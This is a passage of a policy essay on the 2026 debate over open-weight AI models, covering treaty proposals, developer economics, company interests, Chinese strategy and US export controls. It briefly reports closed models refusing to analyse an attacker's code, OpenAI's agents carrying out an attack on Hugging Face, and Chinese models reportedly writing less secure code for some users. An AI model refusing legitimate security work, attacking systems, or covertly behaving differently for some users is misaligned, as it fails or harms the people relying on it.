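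They also concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers, and that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. The enforcement measures range from sanctions to, as a last resort, targeted military action against facilities developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify such measures, though a reader who doubts that superintelligent AI would be so dangerous will find them out of proportion.

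### Published weights and the enforcement of a treaty

Scher and colleagues write that it isn't feasible to prevent people from using models that have already been published, so their draft treaty would limit further training instead. Someone who had downloaded a model before the treaty could keep running it and fine-tune it on a small scale, but using more than 10²³ operations to improve it would be illegal.

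The treaty would also require countries to stop people from sharing or teaching prohibited research, which could include more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI and ways to spread training across many small sites. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by MIRI's Nate Soares, has a separate draft treaty. Its *Article VIII* would also restrict training methods designed for consumer hardware. Such rules would hit the open-model community hard, because people without a data centre need these methods to train large models of their own.

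A limit on further training of existing models would be hard to enforce. With 16 H100s, a group that inspectors weren't monitoring would need about two years to reach the limit for a new model. If it started from downloaded weights, it could reach the lower limit for an existing model in about ten weeks and then keep training, and inspectors might never find out. It would also start with a capable model that had cost somebody else millions of dollars to train. If the best models had stayed closed, the group would have had to steal one or train its own from scratch.

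Better algorithms make the problem worse by reducing the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

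A published model that was dangerous without further training would pose the most serious difficulty. Inspectors trying to prevent training can concentrate on large data centres, but to prevent people from using a dangerous model, they would have to monitor every computer that could run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560 gigabytes, so the full model wouldn't fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100s, the largest group of chips the draft leaves unmonitored. A compressed version might fit, and many smaller models would fit easily.

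Scher and colleagues therefore say that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". When they wrote the draft in 2025, it wasn't obvious to them that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That may soon change if the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are right about automated AI research, and limits on training might then no longer be enough. The governments in the treaty could order the developer of a closed model to shut it down or run it only under supervision, but they couldn't do that with downloaded copies.

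Pause advocates have a reason to oppose releasing very capable models even if the models do little harm at first, because each release adds to what a future treaty can't control. But they have just as strong a reason to oppose training those models, since a closed laboratory can build a dangerous system, lose it to thieves, or publish it later. MIRI's plan for reaching an agreement starts with the United States and China tracking their chips and research and telling each other about major training runs, whether or not the developers intend to publish the results.

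## Why do companies and accelerationists disagree about openness?

Accelerationists want AI to advance faster, and many of them champion open models. But some people who favour fast progress think open models will slow it, because nobody will spend billions of dollars on a model if a competitor soon gives away one that is nearly as good. Free models also take sales from developers that charge for access and bring business to firms that sell chips or computing. These commercial interests explain a lot of what companies say about openness, but they don't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which make their money in the same way, treat open weights differently.

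### The accelerationist case for open models

Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the case in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wanted companies of every size to build AI as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He thought the danger of AI turning on people was imaginary, so he saw no safety benefit that could justify restrictions. He also expected large companies to use safety rules to shut out smaller competitors. According to Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, Andreessen still claims that Biden administration officials told him in person that they wouldn't allow AI startups. Mowshowitz considers this a delusion.

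Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, sees little danger in publishing large language models because he doesn't believe they can lead to human-level intelligence. He has also argued that if regulators stamp out open-source AI, a few companies will control the systems through which people get most of their information.

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that restrictions on open models are a greater risk "right now" than the models themselves. Cato says open models cost less and are easier to adapt, citing Ben Affleck's use of open-weight models with his own dataset on a film project. It also says open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. Cato accepts that concerns about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in some infrastructure may be valid, but it wants policymakers to treat these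 as general problems, without favouring closed models over open ones.

Cato's argument about risk compares security risks "right now" with the downsides of restrictions, so it would get weaker as models became more dangerous. The article doesn't discuss biological weapons or loss of control, and it wrongly blames Claude for the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out. Cato's argument about liberty is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI being safe. Konwinski makes much the same argument while taking the danger seriously.

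### Could open models slow the frontier down?

Dean Ball thinks accelerationists who celebrate open weights have misunderstood the economics. In observations posted on X on 17 July 2026, as people were first trying Kimi K3, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage capital spending on AI (reproduced in full by the blogger onusoz, 2026). He suspected that accelerationists liked them mainly because governments can't control them.

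Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, reports that after people objected, Ball distinguished between the spread of AI and progress at the frontier. Ball accepted that open models put capable AI in people's hands about as quickly as closed ones do, but claimed that open models slow the improvement of the best models.

He had described the economics in June, in a passage that Willison quotes. A frontier developer has to recover its training costs in the first few months after releasing a model, before competitors catch up and its profit margins shrink.

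An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of that period matters. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month, after running costs, until competitors catch up. It then earns $0.1 billion a month until the developer replaces it, a year after release. If competitors take six months to catch up, the model earns $6.6 billion in total. If they take three, it earns $3.9 billion, less than it cost to train. A closed competitor could also cause this loss, but a free model that anyone can host will probably push prices down further.

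Nathan Lambert, who used to train open models at Ai2, agrees with Ball that open weights slow progress at the frontier. In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026), he writes that open models leave closed laboratories with less profit to reinvest, and that investors will pay less for shares in those laboratories. Unlike Ball, he welcomes the slowdown, because it gives people more time to deal with the hard problems of new capabilities and leaves less power with any one company. He doesn't expect a large effect, since he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will remain among the most valuable companies in the world.

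Other critics reject Ball's measure of progress. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that using AI to solve real problems is also a form of acceleration, and that open models bring AI to agencies and businesses that could never afford a frontier contract. The difficulty Mowshowitz raises is that an open release helps every other developer catch up, because they can all build on it. He still thinks lost profits would probably matter more if developers had to publish their frontier models.

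Kristian Stout, writing for the free-market blog Truth on the Market, thinks Ball contradicts himself by claiming both that a lead is valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment needed to reach it. In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he argues that if customers keep paying for the best models, free substitutes are little threat, and if they switch, the best models weren't worth the extra price. But in the example above, customers value the lead at $1 billion a month, and it still doesn't pay for itself if it lasts only three months.

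### Who would pay for open frontier models?

If companies can't profit from frontier models, someone else has to pay for them. Ball thinks an open-weight world could well end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, which he calls a "dystopian hellscape". He says a surprising number of accelerationists lobbied him while he was in government for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. They wanted startups to train models there with subsidised computing and then give them away.

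Stout replies that "a commodity is not communism". Linux, a free operating system that does many of the same things as Windows, became the foundation of Android and much of the cloud-computing business. Companies made money on the products and services they built around it. A firm can sensibly fund something free if it increases demand for what the firm sells.

Linux is an imperfect comparison because training a model costs so much more. Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that programmers can contribute their own labour to open-source software, but somebody has to buy the hardware and energy for an AI model. He adds that if Chinese developers have relied on distillation as heavily as their accusers say, closed laboratories have been partly paying for open models. In that case, open models would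 also improve more slowly if the closed laboratories cut back. Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* emphasises that running a model costs money too. Most software costs almost nothing to copy, but every answer from an AI model uses computing.

Nvidia's spending is the best evidence for Stout's view. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reports that the company has committed $26 billion to open-weight models over five years and put $7 billion into Poolside, a model developer. It also spent $13 billion on Hugging Face, so a chipmaker now owns the main site for sharing models. Mowshowitz accepts that companies can give away infrastructure, as Google does with Android, but he doubts that giving away models would make financial sense at current levels of AI investment. If the cost of a frontier model keeps rising, even Nvidia might not sell enough extra chips to justify giving one away.

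### What bond investors did when developers released models

Ball's claim is about investment, so investors' expectations are relevant to it. Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, looked for those expectations in the bond market. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it and holding it until it matures. In theory, long-term yields should rise if people think AI will soon make everyone rich or kill everyone, because either prospect gives them less reason to save.

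An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that US government bond yields fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed. For *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), Björkegren added more open models. He had 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, of which 23 were open and 24 closed, and he followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. The periods often overlapped, so he used a regression to estimate the two effects together:

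daily change in yield = effect of nearby open releases + effect of nearby closed releases + average trend + unexplained remainder

The effects depend on how many days before or after a release the trading day falls, and he added up the effects to get the total change.

Fifteen days after a closed release, yields on 30-year government bonds had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to the trend, while after an open release they had risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points. If the two kinds of release had the same effect, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The rise after open releases is less certain on its own, and in some of his checks it was hard to distinguish from the trend. When he combined all 47 releases, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

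Open models tend to be weaker than closed ones, and many are Chinese, so either difference might have explained the result. Björkegren found no consistent pattern when he split the releases by performance or distance from the frontier, or compared Chinese open models with others.

It is much harder to say why yields moved. Investors might have expected open models to bring faster growth or a greater chance of catastrophe, and either would push yields up. Björkegren also suggests that open models let more kinds of firms invest in AI, which would increase the demand for money now. That would count against Ball's argument, although he was talking about spending at the frontier, not across the whole economy.

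The result also rests on a small number of events. Björkegren has to assume that developers' release dates didn't coincide with other news about the economy. His 47 periods of 31 trading days add up to about twice the number of trading days in the years he studied, so the periods overlap, and he had to separate the effects of releases that were often only days apart. His results for share prices were too imprecise to show which companies investors expected to gain from openness.

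### Ball's other reason, and his new job

Ball also expects open weights at the frontier to become too dangerous. He supported openness in 2024, but wrote that frontier AI might one day become too dangerous to open source. In a July 2026 follow-up that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said that day was getting close, barring a major breakthrough in safety. He thought models as capable as Kimi K3 made the world only a little more dangerous, a risk he might accept. Mowshowitz says Ball opposes banning Chinese open models.

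By then Ball worked for OpenAI, which sells closed models, as his critics soon pointed out. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, compared him to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new brand of taco. Ball had changed both his employer and his view of how close the danger was, so it's reasonable to wonder which change mattered more. But two years earlier, before he had any reason to protect OpenAI's sales, he had said what would change his mind. Mowshowitz, who follows his work closely, also found the post consistent with what Ball had said before he took the job.

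### What each company sells

The table shows how good open-weight models affect the businesses of eight companies that have taken part in the dispute.

| Company | What it sells | Likely effect of good open models |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for training and running AI | More customers for chips, but possibly less spending by closed laboratories |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Cloud computing, including access to other companies' models | More models to host and less dependence on any one developer |
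| Meta | Mostly advertising | Little revenue at risk, and less power for its rivals |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to their own closed models | Lower prices and less time to recover training costs |
| Moonshot and Z.ai | Access to their own models | More users and attention, but competition from other hosts |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most to lose from open models. *Kimi*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, cites an estimate that Anthropic keeps more than 80% of its API revenue after the cost of running the models. At 80%, customers pay five times that cost. A company hosting an equally good open model with the same running costs could charge half as much and still keep 60% of its revenue. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 came out. Chizhik reports that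 Chinese open-weight models accounted for around 61% of the text processed in spring 2026 by OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That probably overstates their share of the whole market, because people use OpenRouter to compare and switch between models.

Nvidia profits when more organisations train and run models. Artzi adds that Nvidia is also safer with many small customers than with a few that are big enough to design their own chips, as Amazon and Google already do. There are limits to who Nvidia sells to, however. It took in $115.84 billion in its latest quarter, but Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief* reports that its forecasts assume no revenue from chips for Chinese data centres.

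Open models have also hurt Nvidia at least once. Its shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, and Björkegren notes that commentators blamed the model. Investors apparently feared that cheap, capable models would reduce demand for chips. If Ball is right that open weights discourage capital spending, Nvidia is supporting models that could reduce orders from some of its largest customers.

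Jensen Huang runs Nvidia again, despite the Gulf News headline. He resigned on 11 November 2026, and the board voted to reinstate him on 22 November, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). Nvidia announced his return as president, chief executive and board member the next day. His absence was too short to show whether Nvidia's enthusiasm for open models depends on him.

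Microsoft and Amazon have interests on both sides. They earn money when customers run models in their data centres, whoever made the models. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. Microsoft steered the July open-weights letter anyway, so it may expect to gain more from hosting many models than it could lose on its OpenAI stake.

Releasing weights is a way for Moonshot and Z.ai to get noticed. Lambert, who has visited several Chinese labs, thinks most of them want to build the best possible models, much like OpenAI and Anthropic. He says they first released their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. Ball suspects their reasons are partly ideological, but he also thinks few people would pay for closed Chinese models that were behind the frontier. Scientific American points out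 that a shortage of computing capacity also gave Moonshot a practical reason to release Kimi K3's weights.

### Did beliefs about risk change when companies changed their policies?

A greater fear of AI may only partly explain OpenAI's move away from openness. The company published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, and later said that more capable models could do harm, for example by helping people run influence campaigns. As Björkegren notes, some observers pointed out that OpenAI became secretive just as its models became worth paying for. These explanations could both be true, since a model that writes more convincingly is more useful to propagandists and to paying customers.

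A change in OpenAI's view of the danger doesn't easily explain its return to open weights. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He didn't say that AI had turned out to be safer. When OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, it argued that the release was safe because similar models were already available. That argument concerns only the danger added by one release, so a company can make it while becoming more worried about AI in general. R1's popularity also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to offer an open model.

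Meta has changed its position more often. After someone leaked the weights of the first LLaMA in March 2023, Meta tried to get them taken down, but in July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. A year later, Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models should be safer because more people could examine them. He added that Meta wouldn't lose revenue by giving Llama away, because it doesn't sell access to models.

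In July 2025 he sounded more cautious, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. This is the clearest case of a company linking a change in its position on openness to a change in its view of the danger. But Meta was also spending far more on AI by then, so it had more to lose by giving its best models away. A year later Lambert listed Meta's leading model, Muse Spark 1.1, without the open-weights label he gave to Kimi K3.

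Meta then moved back towards openness, releasing an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026. In interviews the month before, Zuckerberg had voiced the same fear of concentrated power as in his opinion piece, according to CTech's *The battle over open AI models intensifies*. In the remarks it quotes, he didn't suggest that the safety concerns of 2025 had gone away. CTech observes that Meta's models trailed those of some competitors, which gave the company a reason to want a more open market. Zuckerberg's caution in 2025 may have been sincere, but Meta's commercial position would explain all of its changes on openness at least as well.

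Alibaba moved toward openness without making any obvious statement about risk. It used to offer its largest models only through its own cloud service, but in July 2026 it announced that it would publish the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Mowshowitz guesses that it did so because its closed models weren't good enough to compete for paying customers.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has added conditions. Tunguz reports that it released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Two days later it released its flagship, GLM-5.3, under stricter terms. Companies that sell access to the model and have more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. Tunguz doesn't link to the licence, so the exact terms may differ.

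Revenue would be an odd way to decide whom to review if Z.ai were mainly worried about misuse. A small host with no staff watching for criminals is probably a bigger danger than a large cloud company with a security department. Large hosts reach more people, so the rule has some value for safety. But they are also the companies most able to take Z.ai's customers, and a required review would give Z.ai leverage over them. Tunguz sees such rules as a way to let developers experiment for free and charge the biggest companies later. The rule also weakens one of Stout's arguments. He doubts that a laboratory could give away models to damage its rivals and then raise prices enough to recover the cost. Although a laboratory can't take back weights it has published, it can attach stricter terms to its next model.

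### What business interests leave unexplained

OpenAI signed the July letter defending open weights, including those of its competitors. On a simple view of its interests, we would expect it to have refused, as Anthropic did. Signing could still have been self-interested, since it had little downside for OpenAI. According to a New York Times report summarised by CTech, OpenAI and Anthropic had both been lobbying American regulators about the risks of open models, especially Chinese ones, so OpenAI may have been protecting its business in private while supporting openness in public. But if signing and refusing would both count as self-interested, we can't use self-interest to predict which OpenAI would do.

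OpenAI and Anthropic sell nearly the same thing to the same kinds of customers, yet OpenAI has published the weights of some models, while Anthropic has kept those of its Claude models private. The difference could come from their leaders' beliefs, or from their histories and reputations. OpenAI began by promising openness, and people still criticise it for breaking that promise, whereas Anthropic has always marketed itself as focused on safety.

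People also take positions that don't fit their employers' interests. Artzi works for Google DeepMind, which sells access to closed models, yet he calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. He still thinks the safety arguments for closed models have some merit, and compares the choice to one between leaving a pistol on a table and locking it in a cabinet. He sees self-interest on every side of the debate, including among academics who support open models because they need them.

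Max von Thun works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, so he has reason to distrust the closed laboratories. But he says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he thinks many of their fears about safety are "very genuinely held". Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, also believes American laboratories are worried about safety, though she finds it suspicious that they started calling for a slower pace just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. Von Thun wants to keep companies from deciding what counts as safe, since an outside regulator could act on a real danger without judging whether the company that reported it was sincere.

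## Why do governments promote open models, and when do they restrict them?

Governments promote open models mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. They want other countries to adopt their technology, and AI that no foreign government can cut off. A government whose companies lack chips may also hope that openness will help those companies catch up. Governments tend to restrict a rival's models or the models that are easiest to control, which aren't always the most dangerous. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to switch off two closed models worldwide. Less than two months later, US officials reportedly told developers that the government wouldn't test any open models.

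### Giving models away to win foreign users

When President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and presented China as providing AI for everyone's benefit. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that he also promised to help developing countries build their AI capacity. A day earlier, 29 countries had set up a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

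Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating what Huawei did with telecoms equipment. Chinese companies give away the weights and sell related products and services, and foreign users come to depend on Chinese suppliers. For instance, a ministry that builds a service on Alibaba's Qwen model might later rent its servers from Alibaba too.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A phone company has to replace hardware on its towers to remove Huawei equipment, but someone who has downloaded a model can move it to another host or keep running the same version indefinitely. The American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor is already considering phasing out Chinese models. Users are more likely to depend on China for the next model, since very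 few countries could train a replacement.

### Does China have a single strategy?

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees in the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) call the release of open weights "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also say state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses.

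This is good evidence that the Chinese government wants open models and supports the companies that make them. It doesn't show that the government decides which models the companies publish, and they have behaved too differently for that to seem likely. Alibaba kept its flagship Max models closed until July 2026, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were publishing theirs. ByteDance published a smaller model, Seed-OSS, in 2025 but kept the models behind its Doubao chatbot closed. Moonshot and Z.ai publish their best models with conditions for large companies. The companies' commercial interests explain most of these choices without any instructions from Beijing.

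China's government also has a use for open models at home. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that China uses the term "General AI", unlike the American "AGI", for AI with broad abilities that serves development goals such as higher manufacturing productivity, often through models tailored to one industry. A manufacturer can tailor an open model without asking its developer. Xi also linked openness to AI's spread into the physical world, where China's factories and robotics companies give the country an advantage.

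Beijing may not be fully committed to openness, though. A week after Xi's speech, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. The House chairmen mention similar reports about foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing has adopted such limits, they didn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

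The chairmen suspect a plan to make the world dependent on cheap models and then raise the price. Talk of export limits is consistent with that theory, but it could also come from an ordinary disagreement between officials who want foreign users and others who don't want to give away valuable technology.

### Catching up without enough chips

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Open weights ease the resulting shortage, because companies outside China can run a Chinese model on their own hardware, and Chinese developers can build on each other's published models without repeating the same expensive training. But a company still needs many chips to train a new flagship model.

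Some Chinese developers have rented the chips abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this by requiring licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators already providing this computing must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

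Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the company who says losing all overseas access could stretch the time between major releases from the usual six months to a year or more. The same person thinks Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is already late, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation.

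Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two measures work at different speeds because they affect different stages of training. Blocking distillation delays a model's next update, since developers use the outputs of other models mainly in post-training, when they refine an existing model. Limits on computing delay pretraining, the much larger job of building a new model's basic abilities.

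The predictions about delays come mostly from anonymous sources, and the companies may find ways around the rule. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, and the consultant Paul Triolo expects it to be clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it claims performs as well as models three or four times its size.

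American policy on chips has been inconsistent as well. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

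### The order that switched off Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as its most powerful public model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or its more restricted model Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check every user's nationality as they used the models, so it switched both off for everyone.

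The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic called it disproportionate and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the ability that worried the government. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that the shutdown lasted two weeks and that the government then gave Anthropic limited permission to release Mythos 5.

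Few organisations could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days, so the immediate harm abroad was probably small. The precedent matters more to other governments, because an American official could make a closed American model unavailable to their hospitals and ministries overnight, even if they were allies and had done nothing wrong. Governments that already wanted their own AI could cite the order as a reason, and those that had been content to rent American models had to consider what they would do if they lost access to them.

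Chinese companies saw an opportunity in the shutdown. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June and cited the shutdown as evidence that nobody could rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. The Next Web reports that six weeks later, investigators used GLM-5.2 to study the attack on Hugging Face because closed American models had refused to analyse the attacker's code.

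An order like this would be harder to use against an open model. US export rules generally don't cover information that its owner has published for anyone to obtain, and copies of the weights would remain in other countries anyway. This helps foreign governments that want a reliable supplier, but it also gives the US government less power over an open model than over an equally dangerous closed one.

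### Europe's exemption and a Swiss public model

The European Union has been trying to reduce its dependence on American and Chinese technology. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a possible "third stack", in which middle powers would combine open models with hardware from a range of suppliers. These countries would need to agree on common standards for what they buy, so that they could bargain as one large customer.

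The EU's AI Act gives open models a limited advantage. It requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 waives this requirement if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A licence like Kimi K3's probably wouldn't qualify, because large companies need Moonshot's permission to use the model commercially.

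The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer of an open model then has the same duties as the developer of a closed one. It must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't prohibit publishing the weights of such a model, although a developer might struggle to reduce risks from copies it can't control.

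The threshold leaves out some capable models, including DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. More will be left out as algorithms improve, unless the Commission lowers the threshold or names those models individually.

Switzerland has also paid for an open model. In September 2025, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, along with its weights, training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. They trained it on a public supercomputer and included languages that commercial developers often neglect, such as Romansh. A Swiss hospital can use Apertus without the risk that a foreign company will withdraw it. But the larger version has 70 billion parameters, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3, and the supercomputer runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

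An open model removes only one kind of dependence. Brookings (2026) identifies potential choke points in areas ranging from minerals and energy to networks and skilled workers, and recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries map what they rely on and diversify their suppliers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* adds that the leading companies' advantage increasingly comes from what they provide around a model, including safety tools and help with legal compliance. It also recommends that Europe invest in safety alongside open models, because a country that runs a model independently has to manage the model's dangers itself.

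### How American policy changed after 2024

After the public comments that Dean Ball analysed, the NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the government shouldn't restrict the weights of models then available. It didn't have enough evidence to say either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the added danger of open weights, compare it with agreed thresholds and be ready to act if those thresholds were crossed.

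In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that controlled the weights of only the most powerful closed models and exempted published weights. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule on 13 May and, according to Gomes, told officials not to enforce it.

President Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, supported openness more strongly than the NTIA had. It said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that the government should encourage them but leave release decisions to developers. While the NTIA had mostly considered whether open models were dangerous enough to restrict, the Action Plan also addressed whose models the rest of the world would use, an issue that the success of Chinese models had made urgent.

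Some officials wanted restrictions on Chinese models even then. Axios found that the Commerce Department had drafted rules against them as early as summer 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked the drafts, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The release of Kimi K3 and White House staff changes helped supporters of restrictions regain influence in July 2026. Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, in addition to the distillation that had prompted Bessent's threat of sanctions. Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture.

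Senior officials then debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese open-weight developers. The administration backed off for the time being after technology companies objected, and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Trump was also due to host Xi in September, and industry officials expected no tough measures before then.

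On 4 August White House officials reportedly told AI companies that open-weight models wouldn't go through the government's new safety tests. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reports that the exemption also covers American open models, such as Nvidia's, though The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* presented it as a reprieve for Chinese developers. The tests were voluntary, so the government couldn't have made the Chinese developer Moonshot take them anyway. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the White House hadn't published its testing rules.

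The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill in Congress, would promote American open models by having the Commerce Department look for barriers to their adoption. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", though these assessments would not ban any model. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from Evans' office, lists the risks they would cover, which include censorship, leaks of personal data and help with biological or nuclear weapons.

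The bill describes those assessments as a check on foreign models, although an American model that could help someone make a virus would be just as dangerous. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill's supporters of "blatant double standards". The newspaper has political motives, but it's right on this point. A model's foreign origin is a reason to check it more closely for spying or censorship, but it doesn't show how much the model could help someone make a virus.

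The table shows where the main American measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Sanctions or a blacklist over distillation | Threatened in July, with none imposed by mid-November |
| Ban on American cloud companies working with Chinese open-weight developers | Discussed in the summer, then set aside |
| Government safety tests | Voluntary, with open-weight models reportedly exempt |
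| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, not yet law |
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies | In force, under an order made public in October |
| Public disclosure of companies' use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Recommended by the two House chairmen on 20 November |
| Licences for overseas computing | In force since 19 November |

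Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it. But as of mid-October, the department hadn't added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A month later, the Hindustan Times reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that officials had still stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies.

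PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, lists the Open-Source AI Leadership Act as being with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### Could a ban on Chinese models work?

Whether a ban on Chinese models would work depends on what the government wants it to achieve. It could keep the models out of government offices and large American companies, but it could do very little about criminals, who can download the weights from another country or use copies they already have.

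The case for restricting Chinese models is strongest in sensitive places. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China worry that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. They point out that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment years after the first official warning. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A hospital or a power company could reasonably avoid such a model even if most people could use it safely.

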